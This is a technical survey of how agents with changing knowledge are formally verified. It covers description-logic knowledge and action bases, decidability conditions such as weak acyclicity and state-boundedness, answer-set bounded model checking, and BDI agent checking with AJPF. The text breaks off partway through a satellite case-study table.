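A description logic is a language for general knowledge about classes of objects, called concepts, and relations between two objects, called roles. General statements, such as that nothing is both an order and a parcel or that everyone lives in only one city, form an ontology. The data are facts about individual objects, such as Order(o₁) or packedIn(o₁, p₁). The agent believes whatever is true in every situation that fits both the ontology and the data. A fact that does not follow from them is unknown, not false.

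Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2013), in *Description Logic Knowledge and Action Bases*, combined such a knowledge base with actions that change it. A Knowledge and Action Base (KAB) has four parts:

- an ontology, which never changes;
- the initial data;
- a set of actions, each with a list of effects;
- a set of condition-action rules, which determine when the agent may execute each action.

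An effect has a query on the left and facts on the right:

Order(x) ⇝ Parcel(parcel(x)), packedIn(x, parcel(x))

For every order x in the current data, this effect puts two facts into the next state. Everything else disappears unless another effect copies it, so most actions also include an effect that copies all the old facts.

The expression parcel(x) is a call to an outside service, here a warehouse system that assigns a parcel to each order. It stands for the object the service returns, which is always the same for the same call. The agent may not know whether two expressions stand for the same object, but it can sometimes infer this from the ontology. In a comic-book example by Bagheri Hariri and colleagues, a villain who lives in city1 challenges a superhero in Gotham and moves there. The action copies the villain's old address along with everything else. Since everyone lives in only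 one city, the agent infers that city1 and Gotham are the same place. To model a move, a designer would have to delete the old address first. The mistake would be permanent, because a KAB never drops an equality it has inferred.

### Following an object through time

Requirements for KABs use a first-order version of the μ-calculus, a temporal logic that can express everything in computation tree logic. The formula ⟨−⟩φ means that φ is true in some next state, and [−]φ means that it is true in all of them. The operators μ and ν define sets of states. An avoidance property looks like this:

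νZ.(∼∃x (Cancelled(x) ∧ Shipped(x)) ∧ [−]Z)

Here νZ selects the largest set Z of states that satisfy the condition and whose next states all belong to Z again. It therefore does the work of AG: the agent never believes that an order is both cancelled and shipped. A goal property uses μ, which selects the smallest suitable set:

∀x (Order(x) → μZ.(Delivered(x) ∨ [−]Z))

The set starts with the states where x is delivered and repeatedly adds the states whose next states are all already in the set, which corresponds to AF. Throughout, x refers to the same order, even if that order later disappears from the data.

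The goal formula covers only the orders that exist now. To cover orders that arrive later, the designer can put the whole formula inside another νY.(… ∧ [−]Y).

A KAB can reach a state in which no action is possible, which cannot happen in evolution frames because another event always arrives. In such a state, [−]Z is true whatever Z is, because there are no next states, so an order desk that gets stuck satisfies the goal formula without delivering anything. Replacing [−]Z with (⟨−⟩⊤ ∧ [−]Z) fixes this, since ⟨−⟩⊤ requires at least one next state.

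### Why the general problem is undecidable

Verifying evolution frames is undecidable because a policy can run any program. In a KAB, each step is easy to compute, but Bagheri Hariri and colleagues proved that even the question of whether the agent can ever reach a state containing a given fact is undecidable. Their proof uses no ontology, negation or restrictions on when the agent may act.

The data describe the tape of a Turing machine, with one object for each cell and facts about its symbol, its neighbours and the position of the head. The tape starts with a single cell, 0. When the head moves right past the last cell, the action calls n(c) to create a new one, so the tape grows to 0, n(0), n(n(0)) and so on. The fact Stop(0) appears when the machine reaches its final state. The agent may execute an action that does not match the machine's next step, but then the head's position is lost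 and Stop(0) can never appear. The agent can therefore reach Stop(0) exactly if the machine halts. The unlimited supply of new objects makes the problem undecidable.

### A test for endless chains of calls

Bagheri Hariri and colleagues found a condition that rules out such chains and that a program can check by reading the rules. They adapted it from research on data exchange between databases. The test draws a graph of the places where an object can occur. Each concept has one node, and each role has two, one for each of its arguments. The effects of the actions supply two kinds of edges:

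- If an effect copies an object from one place to another, an ordinary edge joins the two places.
- If an effect uses an object as input to an outside call, a special edge leads from the object's place to the place where the result goes.

The KAB is weakly acyclic if no cycle contains a special edge.

Suppose the order desk has the effect above and one more, and each action also copies all the old facts:

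Order(x) ⇝ Parcel(parcel(x)), packedIn(x, parcel(x))

Parcel(y) ⇝ Label(label(y))

Special edges lead from Order to Parcel and to the second place of packedIn, and from Parcel to Label. Ordinary edges lead from Order to the first place of packedIn and, because of the copying, from each node to itself. No special edge lies on a cycle, so the rule set passes. If the agent starts with only n orders, it can never have more than 3n objects, because each order leads to one parcel and one label.

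Now the shop decides to replace lost parcels and adds an effect:

Parcel(y) ⇝ Order(replacement(y))

A special edge now leads from Parcel back to Order and completes a cycle, so the rule set fails. A single order o can lead to parcel(o), then to replacement(parcel(o)), then to a parcel for the replacement, and so on forever.

Verification of weakly acyclic KABs is decidable in exponential time (EXPTIME). If no cycle goes through a special edge, calls can nest only as deep as the largest number of special edges on any path, which is two in the rule set that passes. The number of objects is then polynomial in the size of the initial data. Each state is a set of facts about these objects, so there are at most exponentially many states, and an ordinary model checker can check the resulting finite graph.

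The test can reject rule sets that are harmless, because it ignores negative conditions. Suppose the shop replaces only original orders:

Parcel(y) ∧ packedIn(x, y) ∧ ∼Replacement(x) ⇝ Order(replacement(y)), Replacement(replacement(y))

Each original order now leads to at most six objects: two orders, two parcels and two labels. The test still fails because the graph still contains the cycle. The designer can remove the cycle by giving replacements their own concepts, SecondOrder and SecondParcel, with their own packing rule. This version passes unless the ontology includes the axiom that every SecondOrder is an Order. In that case the original packing rule applies to replacements too, and the cycle returns because the test takes such inferences into account.

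Bagheri Hariri and colleagues argue that most business processes are weakly acyclic or that designers can make them so. They leave open how designers could do this systematically.

### A limit for the whole run or for each moment

Weak acyclicity guarantees a broader property called run-boundedness, which means that no run, however long, involves more than b different objects, for some fixed number b. Calvanese, Kharlamov and colleagues (2013) show in *Verification of Inconsistency-Aware Knowledge and Action Bases (Extended Version)* that verification is decidable for every run-bounded KAB. In their version, a call immediately returns an actual value, so one call can have infinitely many results. But if v objects have occurred so far, a verifier needs to distinguish only v + 1 cases, one for each of those objects and one for a new object. Pruning the other branches leaves a finite graph that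 satisfies the same formulas.

However, run-boundedness does not solve the original problem, because an order desk that keeps receiving new orders meets infinitely many objects in a single run. Such an agent can be neither run-bounded nor weakly acyclic. A realistic limit for it is state-boundedness, which restricts how much it stores at any one moment.

In *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015) studied this condition in the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions. A situation is the history of actions so far, and an axiom for each changeable fact states how actions affect it. In their example, a warehouse has a shipping dock and k storage locations, each with room for one item. New items arrive at the dock, a robot moves them around, and items leave from the dock. The warehouse never contains more than k + 1 items, but infinitely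 many can pass through it.

De Giacomo and colleagues proved that verification of bounded theories is decidable and EXPTIME-complete. The proof merges situations that differ only in which objects fill which roles. In the warehouse, properties that do not track a particular item depend only on which locations are occupied. Nine storage locations and the dock therefore give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 abstract situations, however many items ever arrive. Checking this finite graph can confirm that the robot can always empty the warehouse. The robot can also clear any given storage location in at most two steps. If every other location is full, it ships the item at the dock and then moves the stored item there.

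Merging limits the properties that formulas can express. A formula can follow an object from one situation to the next only while the object still occurs in some current fact. It therefore cannot express that a shipped item can later come back, because after shipping nothing distinguishes that item from one that was never there.

| | Run-bounded | State-bounded |
|---|---|---|
| What has a limit | objects in the whole run | facts at any one moment |
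| Endless stream of new orders | impossible | possible if old orders leave |
| Formulas about objects that have left | allowed | not allowed |
| Testing the condition itself | undecidable, but weak acyclicity is sufficient | decidable for a given limit |

The last entry may be surprising, since the test has to cover all future situations. One way to run the test is to block every action that would exceed the limit. The modified theory is then bounded, so a verifier can check whether any action is ever blocked. If none is, the original theory also stays within the limit.

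Designers can also impose a limit, in one of three ways described by De Giacomo and colleagues. A phone can block new photos when its memory is full, although an agent that blocks actions may get stuck if it can't delete anything. A menu of favourite websites can have a fixed number of positions, so that each new entry replaces an old one. Facts can also expire, so that a robot discards its record of where it saw an object unless it sees or moves the object again within a set number of steps.

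Fading can be dangerous when rules use default negation. If the monitoring agent with the rule safe ← not alarm forgets an old alarm, it believes safe again, even though nobody has reported an all-clear. A designer who imposes a limit this way has to verify the agent that forgets, not the original one.

### When new data contradict the ontology

Suppose the ontology says that nothing is both Open and Closed. The data contain Open(o), and an action adds Closed(o) while keeping Open(o). A standard KAB rules out this action in the current state, because its transition graph omits every step that leads to a contradiction. Calvanese and colleagues consider this too drastic when only a small part of the data is affected, so they let a repair service remove the contradiction after the action.

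| Treatment | Rule | Data after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the step | the agent may not execute the action | no next state |
| Bold repair | keep as many facts as possible | {Open(o)} or {Closed(o)} |
| Certain repair | keep only what all bold repairs share | ∅ |

Ten separate conflicts of this kind have 1,024 bold repairs but only one certain repair, which deletes all twenty facts. Unlike causal rejection, neither kind of repair prefers the newer fact.

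Because the agent chooses the action but not the repair, formulas represent them as separate steps. The formula ⟨−⟩⟨−⟩φ means some action followed by some repair makes φ true. The stronger formula ⟨−⟩[−]φ means some action makes φ true whichever repair the service picks. A designer who does not control the repair service should require the stronger formula.

Repairs only delete facts, so they never introduce objects, and every set of data has finitely many repairs. Verification therefore remains decidable for run-bounded KABs, and weak acyclicity is still sufficient under all three treatments.

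The treatments differ more in how useful a positive verdict is. Suppose a monitoring agent has stored Safe(building), and its ontology rules out anything being both Safe and Alarmed. If the agent rejects contradictory steps, it can never believe both, so the avoidance property is automatically true, but the agent also fails to record a real alarm. With certain repair it would forget both facts, and with bold repair it might keep either one.

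Calvanese and colleagues also describe an extended version in which the repair service records which ontology statement the data violated. The designer can then require that no repair ever happens, or that after a violation the agent can reach a point from which it never violates that statement again.

### An ontology that changes with context

General knowledge may hold only in certain circumstances. In *Adding Context to Knowledge and Action Bases*, Calvanese, Ceylan and colleagues (2014) attach a condition to each statement of the ontology. In their example, an online retailer normally forbids the people who assemble and wrap orders from also checking the orders' quality. In peak season, the same people do all three jobs. Separate rules determine how the context can change after each of the agent's actions. One can then ask whether every order placed in peak season will eventually be delivered,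 however the context changes.

Since there are finitely many contexts, verification is still decidable for run-bounded KABs, and weak acyclicity still guarantees run-boundedness. The treatment of contradictions is the weak point. Suppose the data explicitly list Ann, who wraps orders, as a quality controller. The ontology allows this in peak season but not in normal season. The model excludes contradictory states, so it omits futures in which peak season ends while Ann holds both jobs, even though the real season will end regardless of her jobs. Calvanese and colleagues acknowledge that a change of context alone can cause a contradiction and suggest adding repairs.

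### Programs whose actions affect unlimited numbers of objects

A bounded theory can't describe an action that changes an unlimited number of facts at once, such as deleting a folder that may hold any number of files. Research on Golog, a programming language based on the situation calculus, deals with such actions. A Golog program can leave open which of two things the agent does, how many times it repeats something, or which object it acts on.

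Claßen and Lakemeyer developed a verification method for Golog programs in 2008, but it may run forever. Claßen and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, found restrictions that make the problem decidable. At first these allowed only actions with very simple effects, for example actions that affect only the objects named in them. Zarrieß and Claßen (2016), in *Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions*, extended the result to actions with wider effects. Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, summarise the conditions:

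1. All formulas belong to a fragment of first-order logic with only two variables, plus the ability to count objects.
2. The effects are acyclic, meaning that which objects gain or lose a property never depends, directly or through other properties, on that same property.
3. The program names all its actions in advance, including the objects they act on, so it can't pick an object while it runs.

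If any one of these conditions is missing, verification is undecidable even if the other two hold.

An action violates the second condition, that effects be acyclic, if it infects every computer linked to an infected one. The infection has spread one link after one execution, two links after two, and so on. Each execution produces a new condition for being infected, so a verifier would have to track infinitely many conditions. Deleting everything in a folder has acyclic effects, because the files affected depend on what is in the folder, not on what the agent deleted before, and repeating the action has no further effect. When effects are acyclic, only finitely many can accumulate, and a verifier can sort the infinitely many possible worlds into finitely many types.

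Because of the third condition, Golog programs of this kind complement bounded theories. They can affect any number of unknown objects at once, but they can't respond individually to each new customer. An agent in a bounded theory can, as long as it doesn't have to remember too many at the same time.

Hofmann and Claßen use the same conditions to construct policies as well as to check them. A Golog program describes roughly what the agent should do, and a temporal formula states the goal. The environment may perform any number of actions before the agent can respond, and the policy may not exclude any of them. Their method builds a finite game whose states record the type of world, the accumulated effects, the rest of the program and the unmet part of the goal. It then searches for a policy that wins whatever the environment does. The method proved feasible in experiments on domains with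 an unlimited number of objects.

The result holds only if the environment eventually stops acting, much as k-maintainability requires pauses. The agent must also be able to observe the relevant facts, because the policy may depend on which world is the real one.

An agent that acts in the world also has to keep its own knowledge base up to date. One way is progression, which replaces the knowledge base after each action with a new one that describes the current state. In general the new knowledge base needs second-order logic, which is more expressive and harder to reason with. First-order logic is enough for several classes of actions, including acyclic ones, but nobody had systematically analysed how large the result becomes. Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, proved that under reasonable assumptions it grows only polynomially.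 For actions that affect only the objects named in them, the size is at most proportional to

2ᶜ · (n + m)

where n is the size of the old knowledge base, m is the size of the axioms about effects, and c is the number of individual facts that the action can change. With a fixed vocabulary c has a constant limit, so the growth is linear. If the knowledge base starts in a suitable decidable fragment, such as first-order logic with two variables, it also stays there, and the agent can always answer queries about it.

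These limits apply to one action at a time, so even with linear growth the knowledge base can double with every action. Twenty doublings would make it more than a million times larger, so an agent that runs for a long time would need to simplify its knowledge base regularly.

### Checking one change for all possible parameters

Sometimes the designer needs to check only the next change rather than every possible future. *Actions over Core-closed Knowledge Bases* (Cauli, Ortiz and Piterman, 2022) considers engineers about to change a cloud deployment, for instance by creating a storage bucket or deleting an encryption setting. The core of a core-closed knowledge base describes the configuration and is complete, so whatever it does not contain is false. Knowledge outside the core may be incomplete. Engineers can query what must be true, given this knowledge, and what may be true.

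An action preserves a query if the query has the same answers before and after the action, whatever parameters the engineer chooses. There are infinitely many possible names for a new bucket, but names that do not occur yet are interchangeable. If the knowledge base contains n objects and the action has a parameters, it is enough to try the n known objects and a new ones for each parameter, which gives

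(n + a)ᵃ

combinations. For 1,000 objects and two parameters, this is 1,004,004. For a fixed action and query, the whole check takes time polynomial in the size of the data.

The check must also test whether the changed knowledge base is still consistent. Cauli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, an action leaves the core incomplete, for example by deleting a bucket's logging configuration when every bucket must have one. The action's designer has probably forgotten something. In the second, the action is fine but conflicts with an assumption about the rest of the system. For example, a new bucket might send its logs to an existing public bucket, although the engineers assumed that no public bucket stores logs. They must then revise the assumption or forbid the change.

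An action preserves a query only if it leaves the answers unchanged, so even an action that removes a security problem fails the check. The check covers only one action on one given knowledge base, so the engineers must repeat it after every change. Whether some sequence of actions can reach a given state is again undecidable if the actions can keep introducing new objects. For that question, Cauli and colleagues fix a finite set of objects in advance.

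## How can a logic-program solver carry out the check?

Eiter and colleagues noted that symbolic model checkers such as NuSMV are a poor fit for checking the finite transition graph, because their input languages cannot always describe an agent's transitions compactly. Working out what the agent believes may require a search through answer sets.

Answer-set solvers such as clingo and DLV are built for that search. The designer can therefore write the agent, the possible events and the violation of the requirement as one logic program. Each answer set then describes a run that violates the requirement.

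### A run as a logic program

In *Bounded LTL Model Checking with Stable Models*, Heljanko and Niemelä developed this approach for concurrent systems. Bounded model checking looks for a violation with k steps and increases k if there is none. Each fact has a time stamp, so alarm(3) means the agent believes alarm after the third event.

For example, a monitoring agent stores two facts, alarm and patrol. A detector can send the event alarm, and a guard can send arrive, leave and clear. The agent acts on an all-clear only if it believes a guard is on site. An alarm has just come in, no guard is there, and the owner requires AF safe. In the encoding, T ranges over the steps from 0 to k − 1, or from 0 to k in the last two rows.

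| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| exactly one of occurs(alarm, T), occurs(clear, T), occurs(arrive, T), occurs(leave, T) | the solver chooses one event per step |
| alarm(0) | the run starts with an alarm and no patrol |
| alarm(T + 1) ← occurs(alarm, T) | the agent stores a reported alarm |
| alarm(T + 1) ← alarm(T), not reset(T) | it keeps the alarm until a reset |
| reset(T) ← occurs(clear, T), patrol(T) | an all-clear counts only during a patrol |
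| patrol(T + 1) ← occurs(arrive, T) | the agent stores the guard's arrival |
| patrol(T + 1) ← patrol(T), not occurs(leave, T) | the patrol lasts until the guard leaves |
| safe(T) ← not alarm(T) | the agent's original rule |
| ← safe(T) | discard every run that reaches the goal |

The first row is shorthand for ordinary rules that work like p ← not q and q ← not p. For an avoidance property, the designer would replace the last row with a constraint that discards runs without an undesired state, so any remaining run would be a counterexample. This check is not enough for a goal property, because the agent might still come to believe safe at step k + 1.

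### Representing an endless run

If a run returns to an earlier state, the environment can repeat the events in between forever. The solver therefore also chooses an earlier state that must equal the last one:

exactly one of loop(0), …, loop(k − 1)

← loop(L), alarm(L), not alarm(k)

← loop(L), alarm(k), not alarm(L)

Two more constraints do the same for patrol. If a goal property fails in a finite graph, some counterexample has this shape.

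With k = 1, the program has three answer sets, each with one event (alarm, leave or clear). After any of these events, the agent has an alarm and no patrol, so the same event can recur forever without the agent believing safe.

The owner might object that a guard will surely come. EKBL cannot express this assumption as a premise, but the linear temporal logic that Heljanko and Niemelä use can. Its formulas describe a single run, without the quantifiers A and E, and a system satisfies a formula if all its runs do. To assume that every event arrives infinitely often, we require each event E to occur inside the loop:

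seen(E) ← occurs(E, T), loop(L), L ≤ T

← not seen(E)

The program now has no answer set for k = 1, 2 or 3, and eight for k = 4. One of them is this run:

| Event | Alarm afterwards | Patrol afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | yes | no |
| arrive | yes | yes |
| leave | yes | no |
| clear | yes | no |
| alarm | yes | no |

The last state is the same as the first. The guard gives the all-clear only after leaving, so the agent ignores it every time. In all eight counterexamples the all-clear arrives outside the patrol, which suggests the agent should also accept an all-clear from a guard who has just left.

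Linear temporal logic cannot express the recoverability property AG EF g, because a single run cannot show that every possible continuation fails to reach g.

### Evaluating more complex requirements

For requirements with several temporal operators, the solver has to evaluate formulas at every state. Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré (2011), in *Reasoning about Actions with Temporal Answer Sets*, do this with rules. In simplified notation, "eventually safe" becomes

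ev(S) ← safe(S)

ev(S) ← next(S, S′), ev(S′)

where next leads from the last state back into the loop. If safe never holds in the loop, then ev at each state there could be true only because ev is true at the next state, all the way round. Answer sets do not allow such circular support, so ev is false, as it should be. Heljanko and Niemelä attribute the compactness of their encoding partly to this feature. Its size grows only linearly with the system, the formula and k, while the earlier encoding in propositional logic grew faster than linearly with the formula.

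Giordano and colleagues apply their method to an agent that repeatedly checks the mailboxes of two people, a and b, and then either delivers mail to one of them or waits. They require that mail for b eventually gets delivered. The solver finds a counterexample with k = 3, in which the agent begins a cycle, checks both mailboxes, delivers to a, and returns to the first state, while b has mail throughout.

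### When rules change or beliefs are uncertain

In both of these encodings, facts change during a run but rules do not. A designer can still check an agent that receives new rules if there is a finite list of rules that may arrive. Each rule on the list gets a time-stamped fact that records whether the agent has stored it. For the manager's rule safe ← patrol, the encoding contains

safe(T) ← stored(T), patrol(T)

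Suppose the monitoring agent starts with only safe ← not alarm, receives alarm, patrol or the manager's rule at each step, and inserts everything it receives. The solver finds no violation of AG ∼(safe ∧ alarm) for k = 1 or 2, and six for k = 3, one for each order of the three events. If newer rules can override older ones, the encoding also needs rules for rejection. Such encodings are possible. Eiter and colleagues report that the original definition of dynamic stable models translated a whole sequence of programs into a single one.

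The encoding differs from evolution frames in two ways that can make the verdict wrong. The first affects agents with several answer sets. An answer set of the encoding contains only one of the agent's answer sets at each step, but the agent believes only what all of them share. With the rules p ← not q and q ← not p, the solver would find a run in which p holds, although the agent does not believe p. A correct encoding would have to choose a run and then test all the agent's answer sets along it. This puts the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Answer-set programs can still express problems at this level if rule heads may contain disjunctions.

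The second difference is more dangerous because it can hide violations. If the agent's rules have no answer set at some step, the solver discards the whole run. Under the earlier rule fault ← alarm, not fault, an alarm violates every avoidance property in an evolution frame. The solver, however, discards every run with an alarm, so it may report no violation. The designer should therefore first verify that every possible state has an answer set, or write the encoding so that it marks contradictory states as undesired.

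Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré (2015), in *Achieving completeness in the verification of action theories by Bounded Model Checking*, handle uncertainty another way. They treat "the agent knows p" and "the agent knows that p is false" as two separate facts, and p is unknown if neither holds. In their test case, a bomb is hidden in one of several packages, and dunking a package in a toilet disarms it but may clog the toilet. They checked that a package the agent knows to be disarmed stays that way.

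With four packages, the check took about 366 seconds when the solver considered every possible initial state, and 22 seconds when it used facts about what the agent knows. With five packages, the first version timed out after 1,000 seconds and the second finished in 397. The second version cannot express that the agent knows at least one of two things is true without knowing which, so it cannot record that the bomb is in one of the packages.

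### From no counterexample to a proof

If the solver finds no violation within 20 events, there may still be one with 21. Heljanko and Niemelä write that bounded model checking is therefore at its best in "bug hunting". In the systems they study, the easily computed limits on counterexample length are exponential, so checking up to the limit is usually impractical.

A state in the search must include what the formula still requires as well as the agent's facts. If the search stopped when every longer run had to repeat one of the agent's states, it would miss the counterexample with the guard. There, the agent is in the same state at the start, after leave and after clear, but these moments differ in which events still have to arrive before the loop is fair.

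Giordano and colleagues' 2015 method adds this information with a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that accepts an endless run if the run visits certain states infinitely often. The automaton describes the runs that violate the requirement. The solver builds only the part of it that it needs along each path, and checks two things for increasing k:

1. Is there a path of k steps without a repeated combined state? If not, the requirement holds.
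2. Can such a path loop back so that the loop contains an accepting state? If so, it is a counterexample.

Suppose the designer changes the monitoring agent so that it acts on every all-clear. Every fair run now reaches safe, but the plain search would keep increasing k forever. A path that avoids safe can contain only the events alarm, arrive and leave. If each state also records which events have occurred so far, such a path can visit at most six different states. Any such path with six events must therefore repeat a state, so the search stops and proves the goal under the fairness assumption.

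Giordano and colleagues also repaired a version of the mail agent so that, after delivering to one person, it gives priority to the other if that person has mail. Their procedure stopped after 15 steps without finding a counterexample, which proves that mail for person a is eventually delivered.

Such proofs can require much more computation than finding a counterexample. When the agent has to serve full mailboxes in turn, searching for the longest path without a repetition was feasible only for up to six mailboxes, and with six it took 162 seconds.

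### How well the solvers perform

Heljanko and Niemelä tested their method on deadlocks, states in which a concurrent system can do nothing more. One example comes from the dining philosophers problem, in which philosophers sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If each picks up one fork, nobody can continue. The table compares the answer-set solver Smodels with a NuSMV engine that represents sets of states as decision diagrams.

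| Test system | Reachable states | Smodels | NuSMV with decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTES(1) | more than 1,500,000 | deadlock after 32 steps, 0.4 s | out of memory |
| KEY(2) | 536 | none found in up to 29 steps, 2,090 s | 0.1 s |
| 10 philosophers, one move at a time | 59,048 | deadlock after 10 steps, 182.5 s | 0.2 s |
| 10 philosophers, simultaneous moves | 59,048 | deadlock after 1 step, under 0.1 s | not applicable |

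Smodels did not find the deadlock in KEY(2), which has only 536 reachable states. DARTES(1) has far more states, yet its deadlock took less than a second to find. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to running time. The number of steps to a violation often matters more, and allowing independent moves in the same step can reduce that number. For an agent, this is safe only if the order of those moves does not affect its later beliefs.

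The choice of solver can matter too. In 2011, Giordano and colleagues used DLV to find a counterexample for a problem with 12 philosophers, which took 13,036 seconds. In 2015, a clingo version of the same method took 33 seconds on the same type of processor, almost 400 times faster.

The 2015 experiments also compared this older method with the new one based on Büchi automata. In the mail problems, the solver searched for a run in which all the mailboxes are full at some point and the agent then delivers to each person in a given order.

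| Problem | Older method | Method with Büchi automata |
|---|---|---|
| 12 philosophers | 33 s | 147 s |
| 10 mailboxes | 10 s | 4 s |
| 15 mailboxes | more than 1 hour | 28 s |
| 20 mailboxes | more than 1 hour | 183 s |

Giordano and colleagues explain that the older method takes a long time to show that no suitable run exists for the smaller values of k. These timings are more than ten years old, so they are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how large an agent a current solver can check.

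### Temporal operators inside the rules

With time-stamped rules, the designer has to encode every temporal relationship by hand. *Linear-Time Temporal Answer Set Programming* (Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues, 2020) surveys an alternative, temporal equilibrium logic, where rules can contain operators such as □ ("always") and ○ ("next"). The logic also has operators for the past, so a rule can forbid an action if some condition has held since an earlier event.

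The definition of a temporal stable model extends the SE-model test for answer sets from a single state to a whole run. Let **T** be a sequence of sets of atoms T₀, T₁, …, and let **H** be a sequence of the same length with Hᵢ ⊆ Tᵢ for every i. **T** contains what we assume at each step, and **H** contains what we can prove. An implication holds in ⟨**H**, **T**⟩ only if, in both ⟨**H**, **T**⟩ and ⟨**T**, **T**⟩, its condition fails or its conclusion holds. The run **T** is a temporal stable model if ⟨**T**, **T**⟩ satisfies all the rules and no pair ⟨**H**, **T**⟩ with **H** ≠ **T** does.

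For example, suppose an agent tests its sensors at the next step whenever it does not test them now:

□(not test → ○test)

The only endless temporal stable model alternates between no test and a test, starting with no test. Nothing supports a test at the start, so the agent does not test, and the rule then requires a test at the next step. Nothing supports another test immediately after that one. Ordinary linear temporal logic would also allow the agent to test at every step, but most of those tests would have no justification here.

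For finite runs, the same rule has a temporal stable model only if the number of states is even. If the last state had no test, the rule would require another state. So whether a program has a solution can depend on whether runs are finite.

The original version of the logic, from 2007, uses infinite runs and suits systems that never stop. *Temporal Answer Set Programming on Finite Traces* (2018) introduced a finite version, which is more convenient for finding short plans and for diagnosing what went wrong in a finished run. The paper gives two translations into ordinary answer-set programs, one for runs of a fixed length and one that extends the program as the run gets longer. The solver telingo, an extension of clingo, uses the second.

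A designer can use telingo to find a finite violation of an avoidance property. To refute a goal property, the designer would have to add loop constraints like those above. Searching longer runs does not prove that no violation exists. *Temporal Answer Set Programming on Finite Traces* leaves automata-based methods for proving this to later work.

As in the time-stamped encodings, only facts change during a run. A rule after □ applies at every step, so the designer again has to represent a new rule by a fact, for example with □(stored ∧ patrol → safe).

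### An implementation in which rules change

In EVOLP, the rules themselves can change, and an agent adds a rule R by making assert(R) true. Update languages of this kind originally let changes depend only on the current state. *A Logic Programming System for Evolving Programs with Temporal Operators* (Alferes, Gabaldon and Leite, 2009) removes this restriction by adding operators that refer to past states, and shows how to implement the extended language in logic programming. With these operators, the monitoring agent could be programmed to accept the manager's rule only if there has been no alarm since the last patrol. Without them, the designer would have to store a separate record for each such condition.

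These operators help the agent decide what to do next, but they refer to its past, whereas an avoidance or goal property concerns all its possible futures. To verify such a property, the designer would still have to encode every rule that could be added to the program and let a solver choose the events. This is possible if the program has no variables and the event class is finite.

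## How are agent programs with changing beliefs verified in practice?

A solver checks an encoding that the designer writes by hand. If the encoding differs from the program that runs on the robot, the result may not apply to that program. Researchers have therefore built tools for agents that control vehicles, satellites and aircraft, which run the agent's own program and explore all its possible behaviors.

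### Beliefs, goals and plans

Most of these agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces the model to the philosopher Bratman's view of humans as planning agents, which Rao and Georgeff later turned into a logic. Beliefs are the agent's information, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires, which programmers usually call goals, are what it should bring about. Intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues) points out that these terms are metaphors and don't imply a human mind.

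Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification, gives each agent a belief base of facts and rules, a set of goals, and plans of the form

trigger : guard ← body

In a Gwendolen plan, the trigger is a new goal or belief, the guard is a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals, and the body lists what to do. The agent repeatedly takes in percepts (information from its sensors) and messages, updates its beliefs, and acts on a plan whose guard is true. *GOAL-DTU* (2020) describes a similar loop for another agent language, GOAL. In the terms of evolution frames, percepts and messages are the events, and the plans serve as the update policy. Gwendolen's plans add and delete facts, but the rules in the belief base stay the same.

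*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a robot that searches rubble for a buried person. In simplified notation, one of its plans is

+!leave : {B at(X), ∼B human(X), ∼B area_empty, B unchecked(Y)} ← +empty(X), −at(X), +at(Y), move_to(Y)

Here +!leave is the goal of being able to leave, B means "believes", and + and − add and delete beliefs. If the robot is at X, sees nobody there and has yet to check some square Y, it records X as empty, changes its recorded position to Y and starts to move. A rule in the belief base yields area_empty once the robot believes every square is empty. With two squares, a and b, and nobody in sight, the search goes as follows.

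| Situation | Changes to the belief base | Beliefs about the search afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| no position yet | +at(a) | at(a) |
| nobody seen, b unchecked | +empty(a), −at(a), +at(b) | empty(a), at(b) |
| nobody seen, no square unchecked | +empty(b), −at(b) | empty(a), empty(b), area_empty |
| area_empty holds | +leave | the same, and leave |

The robot adds the belief at(b) before it moves. If its motors fail at that moment, it stays in a but believes it is in b. It sees nobody, so it follows its program correctly by recording b as empty and leaving, even if the person is in b.

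### Running the program on every input

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues presented the model checker AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) in 2012 as the first system of its kind. It runs the agent language's interpreter on a special Java virtual machine that can save the state of a running program and return to it later. A check works roughly like this:

1. The agent's program runs until it asks for percepts or messages.
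2. A stand-in for the environment picks one combination from a list of possible inputs. The virtual machine saves the state so that it can come back and try the others.
3. In each new state, AJPF evaluates the beliefs, goals and actions that the formula mentions. For beliefs, it asks the interpreter what follows from the belief base.
4. When a run returns to a state that AJPF has already explored, AJPF goes back to the last saved choice. If it finds a run that violates the formula, it reports it.

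The formulas belong to linear temporal logic, with □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". I write Do f for "the agent's last action was f" and Int f for "the agent intends f", meaning that it has the goal f and has selected a plan for it. For example,

□(B found_human → ◇(B is_free ∨ Int make_free))

means that whenever the robot believes it has found someone, it will eventually believe the person is free or intend to free them.

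Earlier tools checked a translation of the program. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes the first significant one, which translated a variant of the language AgentSpeak into the input language of the model checker SPIN. AJPF checks the program itself, so there is no translation that could introduce a mistake. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) chooses a BDI agent partly because AJPF can check the code that will run in operation in advance, without slowing the agent down. It also suggests translating the verified formulas into natural language so that people without formal training can compare them with the requirements.

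Verification with AJPF is slow because it has to run the interpreter on every combination of percepts each time the agent looks at its surroundings. Ten independent yes-or-no percepts give 1,024 combinations.

### A satellite that lacked some plans

The largest case study in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* is a satellite that must move to the middle of a line of satellites. If a fuel line to one of its thrusters breaks, the agent can switch to another.

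| If this always succeeds | then the agent eventually believes | Thrusters that may break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planning and carrying out the plan | it is holding its position | none | 33 | 10 s |
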